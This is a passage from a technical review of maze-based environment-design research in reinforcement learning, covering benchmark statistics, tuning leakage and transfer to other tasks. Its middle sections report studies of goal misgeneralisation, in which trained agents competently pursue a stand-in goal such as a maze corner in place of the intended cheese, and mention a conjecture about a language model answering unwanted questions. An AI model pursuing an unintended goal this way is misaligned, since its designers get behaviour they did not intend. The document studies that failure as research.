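| Ten, without the two that most favour the leader | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ten, without the two that least favour the leader | 0.13 | 0.23 |

SimpleCrossing and Maze2 together account for half of Robust PLR's lead. If two mazes are left out, that lead can be 0.05 or 0.13, depending on which two. ACCEL's lead over Robust PLR is more reliable, because ACCEL scored higher on eleven of the twelve mazes.

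The suite is also less varied than its twelve tests suggest. Labyrinth2 is a rotated copy of Labyrinth, and the agent's view turns with the agent, so the two mazes look almost the same to it. Four of the twelve tests are branching mazes, so a method good at backing out of dead ends gets credit for that four times. PerfectMaze generates a new maze for every attempt, but it counts the same in the average as Labyrinth, which is a single fixed maze.

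### Tuning on the test mazes

Researchers chose the training settings for the 2021 experiments by comparing agents on Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, three of the eight mazes in the reported results. The 2022 ACCEL experiments also used these three mazes for tuning and included them among the twelve in the results. For the *minimax* library, Jiang and colleagues trained five agents per setting and compared them on Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and a maze they call StandardMaze, noting that earlier papers had used the same three. They then reported averages over the full earlier test suite, which includes all three mazes.

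These results are still literally zero-shot, because the network never learns from the test mazes. But the agent gets information about those mazes through the researchers' choice of settings. The scores therefore measure transfer to mazes the researchers had in mind, and are likely to be somewhat higher than scores on mazes nobody had looked at.

Choosing settings by their scores on the same three mazes used for the final results can make the published score too high, by an amount that depends partly on how many settings the researchers tried. If all the settings are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 0.1, the best of four will look about 0.10 better than it is, and the best of 24 about 0.19 better. Training new agents for the final results removes this luck but keeps any real fit between the chosen settings and the three mazes. If the researchers reuse the tuning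 runs instead, some of the luck stays in the published score.

The number of settings to tune differs widely between methods. In the ACCEL maze experiments, the search covered only two replay rates and two ways of editing, and the other settings came from earlier work. The lists of values for *minimax* allow 216 combinations for DR and 46,656 for ACCEL, although Jiang and colleagues tried only some of them. Rutherford and colleagues took more care over the baseline, tuning PPO for DR first and giving every other method the same PPO settings. In their robot simulator, JaxNav, they used 60 tuning runs for their own method, SFL, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL.

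In the 2022 scores, the leads between methods are about the same on the three test mazes used for tuning as on the other nine. ACCEL leads Robust PLR by 0.18 on the tuning mazes and 0.20 on the others, and Robust PLR leads DR by 0.10 and 0.09. If tuning had produced these leads, they should be larger on the tuning mazes. Some of the nine, such as Labyrinth2, are close variants of the tuning mazes. On the five that aren't, the leads are 0.14 and 0.08. This check is rough, because the mazes differ in difficulty and each score is noisy, but it suggests that tuning explains little of the difference between methods. It can't show whether tuning raised the scores of all the methods together.

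### Luck in training

Two agents trained in the same way with different seeds can end up with very different skills. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that ACCEL agents that started from random mazes solved Maze in 52% of attempts after 20,000 updates, but in 78% after only 10,000 updates in a second experiment with slightly different settings. The standard errors are 26 and 21 points, so chance alone could explain why the agents with less training did better.

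A confidence interval shows how much luck could matter in a close comparison. In JaxUED, Coward and colleagues measured an average of 0.72 for ACCEL and 0.69 for DR, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 over ten agents. The standard error of each average is 0.05/√10, or 0.016, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.016² + 0.016²), or 0.022. With two groups of ten, a 95% interval extends 2.1 standard errors in each direction. ACCEL's lead is therefore 0.03 ± 0.05, so ACCEL could be 2 points worse than DR or 8 points better. If the true lead is 0.03, researchers would need to train about 44 agents per method, more than four times the usual number, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

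With only five agents, chance can affect the results even more. The 95% interval for Robust PLR's lead over DR in the 2022 experiments runs from −0.06 to 0.24.

None of these intervals accounts for differences between implementations. Coward and colleagues quote a score of 0.70 for Robust PLR from the first version of the *minimax* paper, but a later version by Jiang and colleagues gives 0.82. Both are averages over ten agents with standard deviations of 0.03 or less, so variation between seeds can't explain the change. It more likely came from fixing the bugs in the initial release.

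DR scores 0.55 in both versions, so Robust PLR leads it by 0.27 in the later *minimax* results and trails it by 0.03 in JaxUED. Neither experiment's confidence interval includes the other's result. In this comparison, the choice of code base affects the result far more than the choice of seeds.

### How many agents are enough?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting stratified bootstrap confidence intervals instead of standard deviations. Suppose researchers have N training runs on each of several tasks. For each task, a program draws N runs at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the overall score from the drawn runs. The program repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

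The paper tests this method on 200 runs of an agent that plays Atari games. It repeatedly draws a few of these runs, calculates an interval from them and checks whether the interval contains the score from all 200. Ten runs per game were enough for good intervals, but three gave intervals that were too narrow.

The method for computing the interval needs to change for mazes. Researchers normally train a separate agent for each Atari game, so luck in one game doesn't affect another, but in maze experiments they test the same agent on every maze. If the program draws runs separately for each maze, it combines scores from different agents, and strong and weak agents partly cancel out. In the extreme case, where each agent is equally good or bad at all twelve mazes, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Drawing whole agents, each with all twelve of its scores, avoids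 the problem.

Ten agents may also be too few. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an experiment with DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. The researchers calculated confidence intervals from ten runs in several ways, and four of the intervals missed the average over 250 runs. In this example, they needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average. Maze experiments are more like this one than like the Atari experiments, because each agent trains on a single task. Testing ten agents on twelve mazes still gives only ten independent training results.

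### An average that leaves out the failures

Many papers now report an interquartile mean (IQM), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends. To calculate it, researchers discard the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and average the rest. A few extreme scores then have little effect on the average, which is useful when there are few runs.

In the 2022 maze experiments, each method has 60 scores, from five agents tested on twelve mazes. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle 30. ACCEL's IQM is close to a perfect 1, although its ordinary mean is 0.90. Robust PLR's IQM is a little under 0.8, and its ordinary mean is 0.71.

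An agent often solves a particular maze almost every time or almost never, so a score near zero usually means that it can't solve that maze, not that it was unlucky. Suppose that 48 of the 60 scores are 1 and the other 12 are 0. The mean is 0.80, but the interquartile mean (IQM) is 1, because it discards the bottom quarter of the scores, which contains all twelve failures. The IQM is therefore a poor summary of experiments about robustness, where researchers most need to know about failures. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* also reports the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a perfect score. For solved rates, this is one minus the ordinary mean, so it includes every failure.

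The same paper gives ACCEL an 80.2% "probability of improvement" over Robust PLR. This means that if we pick one of these twelve mazes at random, and one agent from each method, the ACCEL agent does better about four times in five, though the figure doesn't measure by how much. The paper explains it as the chance of doing better on a new task from the same distribution, but these mazes were picked by hand and don't come from any distribution.

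Error bars also need careful reading. The bars in Coward and colleagues' IQM plot run from the worst of the ten agents to the best, so they tend to get longer as researchers train more agents, whereas a confidence interval gets shorter.

### Testing agents on their own worst mazes

Rutherford and colleagues propose testing each trained agent on a large random sample of mazes instead of the hand-picked ones, and focusing on its failures. They report conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance for the average result in the worst few per cent of cases.

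1. Draw 10,000 random mazes in which a route exists from the start to the goal.
2. Let the agent attempt each maze ten times and record its success rate.
3. Select the α% of mazes with the lowest success rates. If α is 1, that is 100 mazes.
4. Let the agent attempt the selected mazes again.
5. Average the success rates from the second set of attempts. The result is the agent's CVaR at level α.

The researchers repeat this for every agent and plot the mean and standard error for a range of values of α. At α = 100, the result is the agent's average success rate on random mazes. The check for a route in the first step is needed because impossible mazes, which no agent can solve, would otherwise take the place of the hard ones.

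The second set of attempts corrects a bias. A maze can end up in the worst group because it is hard for the agent or because the agent was unlucky in its ten attempts. If an agent had exactly a 90% chance of success in every maze, bad luck alone would leave it with six or fewer successes in about 128 of the 10,000 mazes. Its 100 lowest success rates would average about 58%. If the agent tried those 100 mazes again, its success rate would be about 90%, its true value.

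A smaller bias remains because ten attempts can't identify the hardest mazes exactly. Some mazes on which the agent was unlucky take the place of harder ones, so the average from the second attempts is likely to be a little higher than the agent's true success rate on its hardest 1%. More attempts in step 2 would reduce this bias.

CVaR scores each agent on its own worst mazes, so it doesn't compare methods on the same ones. Rutherford and colleagues also compare methods on a shared set of 10,000 mazes. For each maze, they average the success rates of all the agents trained with each method. They then plot how many mazes have each pair of success rates, such as 90% for one method and 60% for another. The plot shows whether one method does better on almost all the mazes or just does badly on different ones.

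### The MiniGrid results

The researchers applied the test to MiniGrid mazes with up to 60 walls, using ten agents per method. Most methods scored similarly on the usual hand-designed mazes, but SFL did significantly better than all the others on the worst random mazes. Every method solved the vast majority of the 10,000 mazes, and SFL was only slightly ahead on average, so its advantage came mainly from a small share of difficult mazes.

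SFL may improve performance on difficult random mazes without improving transfer to hand-designed ones. Alternatively, it may improve both, but the hand-designed suite is too noisy to show it. The suite has so few mazes, and agents tend to solve each one either nearly always or nearly never, so a tie is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. A sample of 10,000 mazes has far less of this noise, although chance differences between training runs still affect the results.

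Rutherford and colleagues repeated the test with at most 30 walls, and the gap between all the methods almost disappeared, with the robust versions of the replay methods slightly ahead on the very worst mazes. They point out that difficulty in MiniGrid depends heavily on the number of walls, because more walls allow more complex mazes. In JaxNav, where steering around even a few obstacles can be hard, SFL kept its lead after a similar reduction. SFL's advantage in MiniGrid therefore seems limited to mazes with many walls.

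### Robust to what?

The main objection to this test is that all 10,000 mazes come from the training generator. A high CVaR therefore shows only that an agent can handle rare, difficult mazes of the kind it trained on.

At α = 1, the test measures performance on the hardest 1% of random mazes, but many designed layouts are far rarer than one in a hundred. A random sample will almost certainly not include a four-room layout, and a generator limited to 60 walls can't produce a perfect maze that fills the grid. An agent could therefore do well on its worst random mazes and still fail in Labyrinth.

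The test also suits SFL particularly well. With the listed MiniGrid settings, SFL searches 25,000 random mazes after every 100 updates, or more than a million over a full training run, for ones where the agent sometimes fails. The test then searches mazes from the same generator for ones where the agent still fails. SFL's good result matters if the aim is reliability on random mazes, but it is weaker evidence of a general ability to solve mazes.

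Rutherford and colleagues present CVaR as a test of whether unsupervised environment design makes agents robust to the worst solvable environments, a central claim of the field. However, the minimax-regret guarantee behind that claim covers every maze the generator could produce, including layouts that a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly not contain. Sampling can reveal an agent's common weaknesses, but finding its worst case would require a deliberate search.

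The procedure would work equally well with a generator of perfect mazes. A program can produce 10,000 of these as easily as 10,000 random mazes, and each one has a route to the goal. Measuring CVaR on them would test agents on a large sample of a different type of maze.

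## Does an agent that solves new mazes pursue the intended goal?

A solved rate measures how often an agent reaches the goal square. An agent that misses it may have got lost, or it may have navigated successfully to something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term goal misgeneralisation for agents that stay competent in new conditions but appear to pursue a goal other than the intended one. This can happen even when the reward is correctly specified, if pursuing a proxy goal would have earned about the same reward in training.

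*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to distinguish getting lost from heading for the wrong place. If an agent plans its route with an internal model of its surroundings, improving that model makes it less likely to get lost, but also more likely to reach the wrong place if that is where it is heading.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish the failures. They calculate how probable an agent's route would be if it were heading for some goal, and if it were only reacting in a fixed way to the square in front of it. They classify a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the route is more probable under the first assumption and the reward is still low. In a 20 by 20 grid, the method correctly classified routes they had generated to imitate each failure. But it needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical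 in larger environments.

### A test set that exposes a stand-in goal

Suppose the training mazes always have a piece of cheese in the top right corner. An agent then earns the same reward whether it learns to go to the cheese or to the top right corner. The table shows how often three imaginary agents would reach the cheese in three sets of 100 new mazes.

| Agent | Cheese in the corner in all 100 | Cheese elsewhere in 10 | Cheese elsewhere in all 100 |
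|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese, never gets lost | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Seeks the corner, never gets lost | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Seeks the cheese, gets lost in one maze in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The corner-seeker gets a perfect score when the cheese is always in the corner. Larger grids or stranger layouts would not change that, because they only make the route harder to find. When the cheese is elsewhere in ten mazes, the corner-seeker gets the same score as a cheese-seeker that sometimes gets lost. Only the last set of mazes gives all three agents different scores.

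The last set works because the cheese is never on the way to the corner. In a perfect maze with 97 open squares, a route to the corner might cover 30 of them. If the cheese were on a random square, an agent heading for the corner would run into it in about three mazes out of ten. A good test therefore also records where the agent goes when it misses the cheese.

The MiniGrid maze suite puts the goal in many places, so it would detect an agent that always heads for one corner. But its mazes contain only walls, floor and a single goal square, so an agent that has learned to go to anything that isn't wall or floor would score as well as one that has learned what the goal looks like.

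In a perfect maze, which has no loops, an agent may not need to recognise the goal. The episode ends when the agent steps on the goal square, and an agent that follows the wall will eventually step on every square. Training rewards speed, so trained agents probably do turn towards a goal they can see, but the solved rate can't confirm this. Adding a second object that ends the episode without a reward would test whether the agent recognises the goal.

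### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues ran the cheese experiment with a modified version of the Procgen maze game, which shows the agent the whole maze. They used PPO to train a convolutional network without memory for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, all with the cheese in the top right corner. They then put the cheese in random places, and the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

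A training set of that size is usually enough for an agent to learn to find its way through new mazes, and this agent did. More mazes of the same kind would not have corrected its goal, because going to the corner would have earned the reward in every one.

The researchers next trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a square region in that corner, and varied the region's side from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But location kept influencing them until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers, since going to the corner no longer guaranteed finding the cheese. The agents may have learned to go to the corner region first and then look for the cheese there, which works in every training maze, however large the region.

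In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin in its usual place at the far right mostly ran past a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A few levels with the goal placed anywhere may help more than many levels with the goal shifted slightly, although CoinRun and the maze game differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

An agent can learn a stand-in goal even if it doesn't perfectly match the intended one. In another maze task, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

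In a further experiment, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line at a random location. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar colour. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

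### Inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these networks in detail. It has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They tested it in 5,239 mazes with the cheese outside that region, where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split.

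The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. In some of the other mazes, it reached neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues then used three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. They concluded that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances.

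The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when it was near the corner or only a few steps from where the routes split. The agent also seemed more likely to reach cheese that was closer to the split in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. Only walking distance should affect an ideal agent, so this suggests that the network is drawn to cheese that is nearby in the image. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the straight-line effect was absent or reversed in four, but all 13 were more likely to go to cheese closer to the corner.

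To find where the network represents the cheese, the researchers looked at a layer about halfway through. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Eleven of the channels had high values at the cheese's location.

Mini and colleagues tested these channels by replacing their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely action where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry information about the cheese's location, along with some other information. Averaged over every square of a maze, action probabilities changed by only 1.26% and 0.88% respectively, which the researchers acknowledge is a weaker effect than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

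The researchers could also steer the agent without retraining it. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

Two other edits each worked in only one direction. The first subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. This usually made the agent act as if there were no cheese, but adding the same difference did not make it seek cheese more. The second was a similar edit for the corner, which drew the agent there when added but did not keep it away when subtracted.

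### Training on the mazes that expose the mistake

If a few training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a method that seeks out high-regret levels should find them, because a corner-seeking agent does badly there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea. In the paper, a level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the stand-in goal perfectly there and still do badly at the real one. The other levels are ambiguous, because they reward both goals alike. α is the proportion of distinguishing levels among those the training generator draws.

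Suppose α is 1% and returns lie between 0 and 1. A corner-seeker does as well as possible on 99% of levels and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. In general, the theorem proves that if training stops within ε of the best average return and α is no larger than ε, the result can be an agent that pursues the stand-in everywhere. It doesn't show that this is likely.

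Minimizing the largest regret across levels rules out an agent that waits in the corner. In a maze with the cheese 20 steps away, the best policy earns about 0.98 and this agent earns nothing, so its regret is about 0.98 however rare such mazes are. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum falls at most ε short of the best average return on any mix of levels.

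The agents saw the whole 13 by 13 maze and had no memory. With random training, they misgeneralised until α reached about 10%. With regret-based training, versions of Robust PLR and ACCEL all produced agents that went for the cheese at 1%, and some did so at even lower proportions. The failing agents still did well on ambiguous levels and reached the corner on distinguishing ones, so they were not just lost.

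Agents trained on random mazes learned to go to the corner even when 1% of the mazes (α = 1%) came from the generator that puts the cheese anywhere. A run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million mazes, so more than 15,000 were of this kind. ACCEL stayed reliable even at one in 100,000, the smallest positive proportion tested, when a program supplied the exact best return for each level. Its random draws would have included only about 16 such mazes, but it could keep them and make edited copies.

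Regret-based training simulated about three steps for every step it learned from, so it used more computation than random training, but this doesn't explain its advantage. In a related task with cheese and a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended random training to 1,500 million steps. This was enough at α = 0.1%, but with rarer distinguishing levels the randomly trained agents still did worse than most regret-based agents did after 200 million learning steps.

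This is better evidence for regret-based methods than their scores on the MiniGrid suite, which a well-implemented random baseline roughly matches. Random mazes already contain most of what an agent needs to learn for that suite. In the cheese task, only a small fraction of the mazes contain what the agent most needs to learn, so choosing mazes matters much more.

The remedy has several limits:

- **It needs distinguishing levels.** When α was zero, the standard versions of the methods failed. ACCEL succeeded if its edits could move the cheese to a random square, but then the researchers had supplied the missing variety themselves.
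- **It needs a correct reward on those levels.** If the designers never considered what should happen when cheese and corner come apart, their reward may be wrong there too.
- **It needs good estimates of regret.** In a task with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than random training when it estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past results. Agents rarely achieved a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimates were too low.
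- **Its guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole maze.** Some regret is then unavoidable, and the theorem allows a loss of the same size in other mazes, where the agent could have done perfectly. Beukman and colleagues' refinement of minimax regret addresses this problem.

The researchers also tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some did well on average but failed when the cheese was in particular places.

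### Goals learned in sequence

An agent's goal can also depend on what it learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and another 96 began as copies of these and learned a second goal. Every training maze contained only one object.

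The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, testing 276 pairs for 100 episodes each. Some objects had colours or shapes that were new to the agent. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent across pairs. The researchers scored the objects using the agent's choices in some of the pairs, and for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

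Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. Image resolution may be part of the reason. In the Procgen maze, an image 64 pixels wide shows up to 25 squares across, so an object may be less than three pixels wide, which makes its shape hard to see. Brown and Young drew each square 16 pixels wide. The networks and the shapes also differed, so resolution is only one possible explanation.

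Early goals persisted through later training. If an early goal and a later one shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the later goal's new feature. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a target.

For example, suppose the target is 6, all values start at zero and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 3 each. A red cross is then already worth 3, so training on it adds only 1.5 each to red and cross. Cross ends up at 1.5, but it would have reached 3 if the first goal had been a blue diamond.

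This simplified version also predicts that the agent will still prefer the red diamond, now worth 7.5, to the red cross, worth 6. Under the model's choice rule, the agent would pick its old goal about 82% of the time. In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and learning about one feature can affect another, so its predictions for real agents can differ.

Brown and Young fitted the full model to agents trained in one stage, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so the results for individual agents could partly reflect luck.

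### What carries over to other systems

If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, a learner of any size cannot tell from the reward which one its designers meant. The maze experiments show that, in practice, training can produce competent agents that pursue the wrong goal, even when a small share of the training levels would have exposed the mistake.

The numbers are much less likely to carry over. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference, while random training needed about 10% corrective levels in the corner task and 1% in the dish task. The dish result also depended on the input encoding. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they encoded each once, even random training was fairly robust. If such details matter this much in small mazes, we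 can't use these thresholds to estimate how many corrective examples a very different system would need.

Goal misgeneralisation is also unusually easy to study in mazes. The researchers knew the intended goal and had a good idea of what the agent might learn to pursue instead, so they could build tests in which the two goals required different actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a 2022 conjecture by Rohin Shah and colleagues that goal misgeneralisation led InstructGPT, a language model, to competently answer questions its developers did not want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. But the reward may also have favoured such answers, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Brown and Young hope to understand how several stages of training shape the most advanced AI systems, but their experiments cover only one small network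 design, one learning algorithm and one kind of task.

Studying the network's internals was also easier because the cheese has a location. The layer that Mini and colleagues examined keeps a rough map of the image, so they could find the relevant channels by eye. They could not have searched this way for a goal such as giving honest answers, which has no location.

These results may not apply even to the MiniGrid agents. The agents in all four sets of experiments saw the whole maze and had no memory. A MiniGrid agent sees only a small window and often has to search before it sees the goal, which could make it rely more on a familiar location or prevent it from learning one.

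## Do maze results predict results on other tasks?

Researchers compare training methods in mazes because mazes are convenient, but they hope to learn which methods will work on other tasks. Several groups have run the same methods in mazes and on at least one other task, so we can check whether the ranking of the methods stays the same.

### From mazes to racing tracks

Maze results agree most clearly with results on another task in the 2021 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, who tested five methods in mazes and in a car-racing game. In the racing game, the agent sees an image of the nearby track, steers continuously and earns rewards throughout the lap. The training generator draws smooth closed tracks through up to 12 control points. The 20 test tracks copy Formula One circuits, whose shapes need more than 12 points, so the generator can't produce them.

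| Method | Average return, mazes with 25 wall placements | Average return, Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| DR | 0.4 | 341 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |

The five methods rank in the same order on both tasks, except that DR and REPAIRED tie in the mazes. Two unrelated rankings would match this closely about one time in 60. That figure overstates the evidence, because Robust PLR is a variant of PLR and REPAIRED is a variant of PAIRED, so their results are not independent. All five methods also ran in the same code base, so a flaw that weakened DR in the mazes could have weakened it on the racetrack too.

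How well the maze results match the racing results also depends on the number of walls. With 50 wall placements instead of 25, DR and the replay methods eventually solved nearly all the test mazes. From those results alone, a researcher would have expected DR and Robust PLR to drive about equally well, but Robust PLR scored 534 on the tracks and DR scored 341. The researcher could not have known which wall limit gave the better prediction before running the racing experiment.

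PAIRED came last on both the maze and racing tasks, but probably for different reasons. *Generalization through Diversity* (2023) attributes PAIRED's poor maze results to its generator having to place many walls before receiving any reward. The racing generator picks at most 12 points, and its main problem was that it kept producing tracks that favoured the antagonist.

The methods also change from task to task. Jiang and colleagues scored levels by MaxMC in mazes and by positive value loss in racing, and used different store sizes and replay settings for the two. Level editing must be redesigned for each task. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, ACCEL edits a maze by changing walls or moving the goal, but for a two-legged walking robot it raises or lowers one of eight numbers that describe the terrain. Teoh and colleagues tested their novelty score in mazes, walking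 and racing, but left ACCEL out of racing because the tracks were too complicated to edit.

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares PLR, ACCEL, PAIRED and several variants on four-legged robots. Its title raises the possibility that any gains come from starting with easy tasks rather than from the curriculum. In mazes, an easy start made little difference to ACCEL.

### Robots with laser sensors

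JaxNav, the simulator that Rutherford and colleagues built to test SFL, looks like a maze from above. Its maps are 11 by 11 metres, and walls can fill up to 60% of the one-metre squares. The robot is half a metre wide and uses a laser to measure the distance to obstacles in every direction, up to six metres away. The paper gives the number of readings as 100 in one place and 200 in another.

The JaxNav robot also observes its own speed and the direction of its goal. Its task is to reach the goal without hitting anything, whereas a MiniGrid agent mostly has to find the goal. The robot earns 4 points for arriving and loses 4 for a collision, with smaller rewards for getting closer and penalties for taking time or passing within 40 cm of a wall.

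Movement is harder too. Every tenth of a second, the policy sets a forward speed of up to 1 metre per second and a turning speed of up to 0.6 radians per second. The robot can't reverse, so it has to turn round to leave a dead end. This takes more than five seconds, or over 50 time steps, compared with two steps for a MiniGrid agent.

With one robot, all the methods had similar average success on random maps, but SFL did better on the maps that each agent found hardest. Rutherford and colleagues also tried an "oracle" that scored maps by the agent's failure rate and considered only maps with a route to the goal. On those maps, this score is close to true regret, and the oracle did about as well as SFL. When it could choose from all maps, it did badly because it picked impossible ones. Training on high-regret maps therefore seems sound here, and the weak point is the estimate of regret.

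Their measurements of the level stores support this. Levels in the PLR and ACCEL stores had an average learnability of 0.01 to 0.02, hardly better than the 0.01 for random levels. The levels that SFL selected averaged 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25.

Four robots then trained together on the same map. Each robot's reward combined its own result with the team's. Two half-metre robots exactly fill a one-metre corridor, so they can't pass each other, and one has to wait or turn back. The MiniGrid suite doesn't test this kind of coordination. The usual UED methods didn't beat DR, while SFL beat them all, both on random maps and on hand-designed ones with up to ten robots.

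That comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers chose every method's settings in the one-robot version and reused them for four robots. They also gave each method the same number of network updates, which doesn't count the steps SFL simulates to search for levels. With the listed settings, SFL simulates 10 million search steps for every 6.6 million training steps, so it used about two and a half times as much simulation as DR.

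The fourth task was XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world in which each level has its own goal and its own rules for how objects interact. The levels come from a database of three million rule sets, so ACCEL could not edit them. SFL beat both DR and PLR, even when limited to the same computing time as PLR.

| Result in mazes | Result on the other task | Order kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 wall placements: Robust PLR first, PAIRED last | Car racing: Robust PLR first, PAIRED last | Yes |
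| 50 wall placements: DR and replay about equal, PAIRED behind | Car racing: Robust PLR well ahead of DR, PAIRED last | Only for PAIRED |
| Hand-designed mazes: SFL about equal to most methods | JaxNav, one robot, hand-designed maps: SFL ahead | No |
| Hardest random mazes: SFL ahead | JaxNav, one robot, hardest random maps: SFL ahead | Yes, for first place |
| Hardest random mazes: SFL ahead | JaxNav, four robots: SFL ahead | Yes, for first place |
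| Hardest random mazes: SFL ahead | XLand-MiniGrid: SFL ahead of DR and PLR | Yes, for first place |

For SFL, the test on each agent's hardest random mazes predicted the other results better than the hand-designed suite did. This evidence covers only one method, and the group that invented it ran all four experiments.

### When random training fails

The ranking of methods depends partly on how many of a task's random levels can be solved. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) gave MiniGrid agents instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When they drew the instruction and the grid separately, only 2.7% of the combinations were solvable. In the rest, the grid usually lacked an object the instruction needed. Agents trained with DR solved almost nothing, while those trained with Robust PLR or ACCEL did far better.

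The researchers then drew instructions that mentioned only objects present in the grid, which raised the share of solvable problems to 83.4%. With this change, DR solved about 92% of the hand-designed test problems, as many as Robust PLR and ACCEL. Those two methods improved by only 1 to 3%, because they had already been filtering out unsolvable problems.

Most random mazes on the standard grid have a route to the goal, which helps explain why a good implementation of domain randomisation (DR) does well on them. A tie between DR and replay in mazes is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare on tasks where most random levels are useless.

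### Training on four kinds of map

The choice of generator can matter as much as the choice of levels. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot on maps from four generators. One scatters obstacles in open space, one builds mazes and removes some of the walls, one makes corridors that meet at odd angles, and one assembles warehouses, caverns and other layouts from tiles. The robot has a laser sensor and knows the direction and distance of its goal.

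The researchers trained four policies on one kind of map each and a fifth on all four kinds, all without a curriculum. They trained each policy three times, for 100 million steps, and tested it on 1,000 maps of each kind. The table shows the percentage of maps solved.

| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Odd-angled corridors | Tile maps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
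| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Odd-angled corridors | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tile maps | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Training on a mix of map types generalised best. It did as well in mazes as the maze specialist, although only about a quarter of its training episodes were in mazes. Mazes were the hardest maps for every policy except the maze specialist, which did worse on two of the other kinds.

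However, training on tile maps transferred better than training on mazes. On the three kinds of map it hadn't trained on, the maze-trained policy averaged 64%, compared with 84% for the policy trained on tile maps. In open spaces, the maze-trained policy often drove past the goal and circled it until time ran out. The policy trained on scattered obstacles drove straight towards the goal in mazes and hit a wall 97% of the time.

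### Had the policy learned to plan?

In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues gave the mixed-training policy directions from A\*, a standard algorithm that finds a shortest path on a map. The directions covered the next 2.5 metres of the path. With them, the policy's success rate in mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%.

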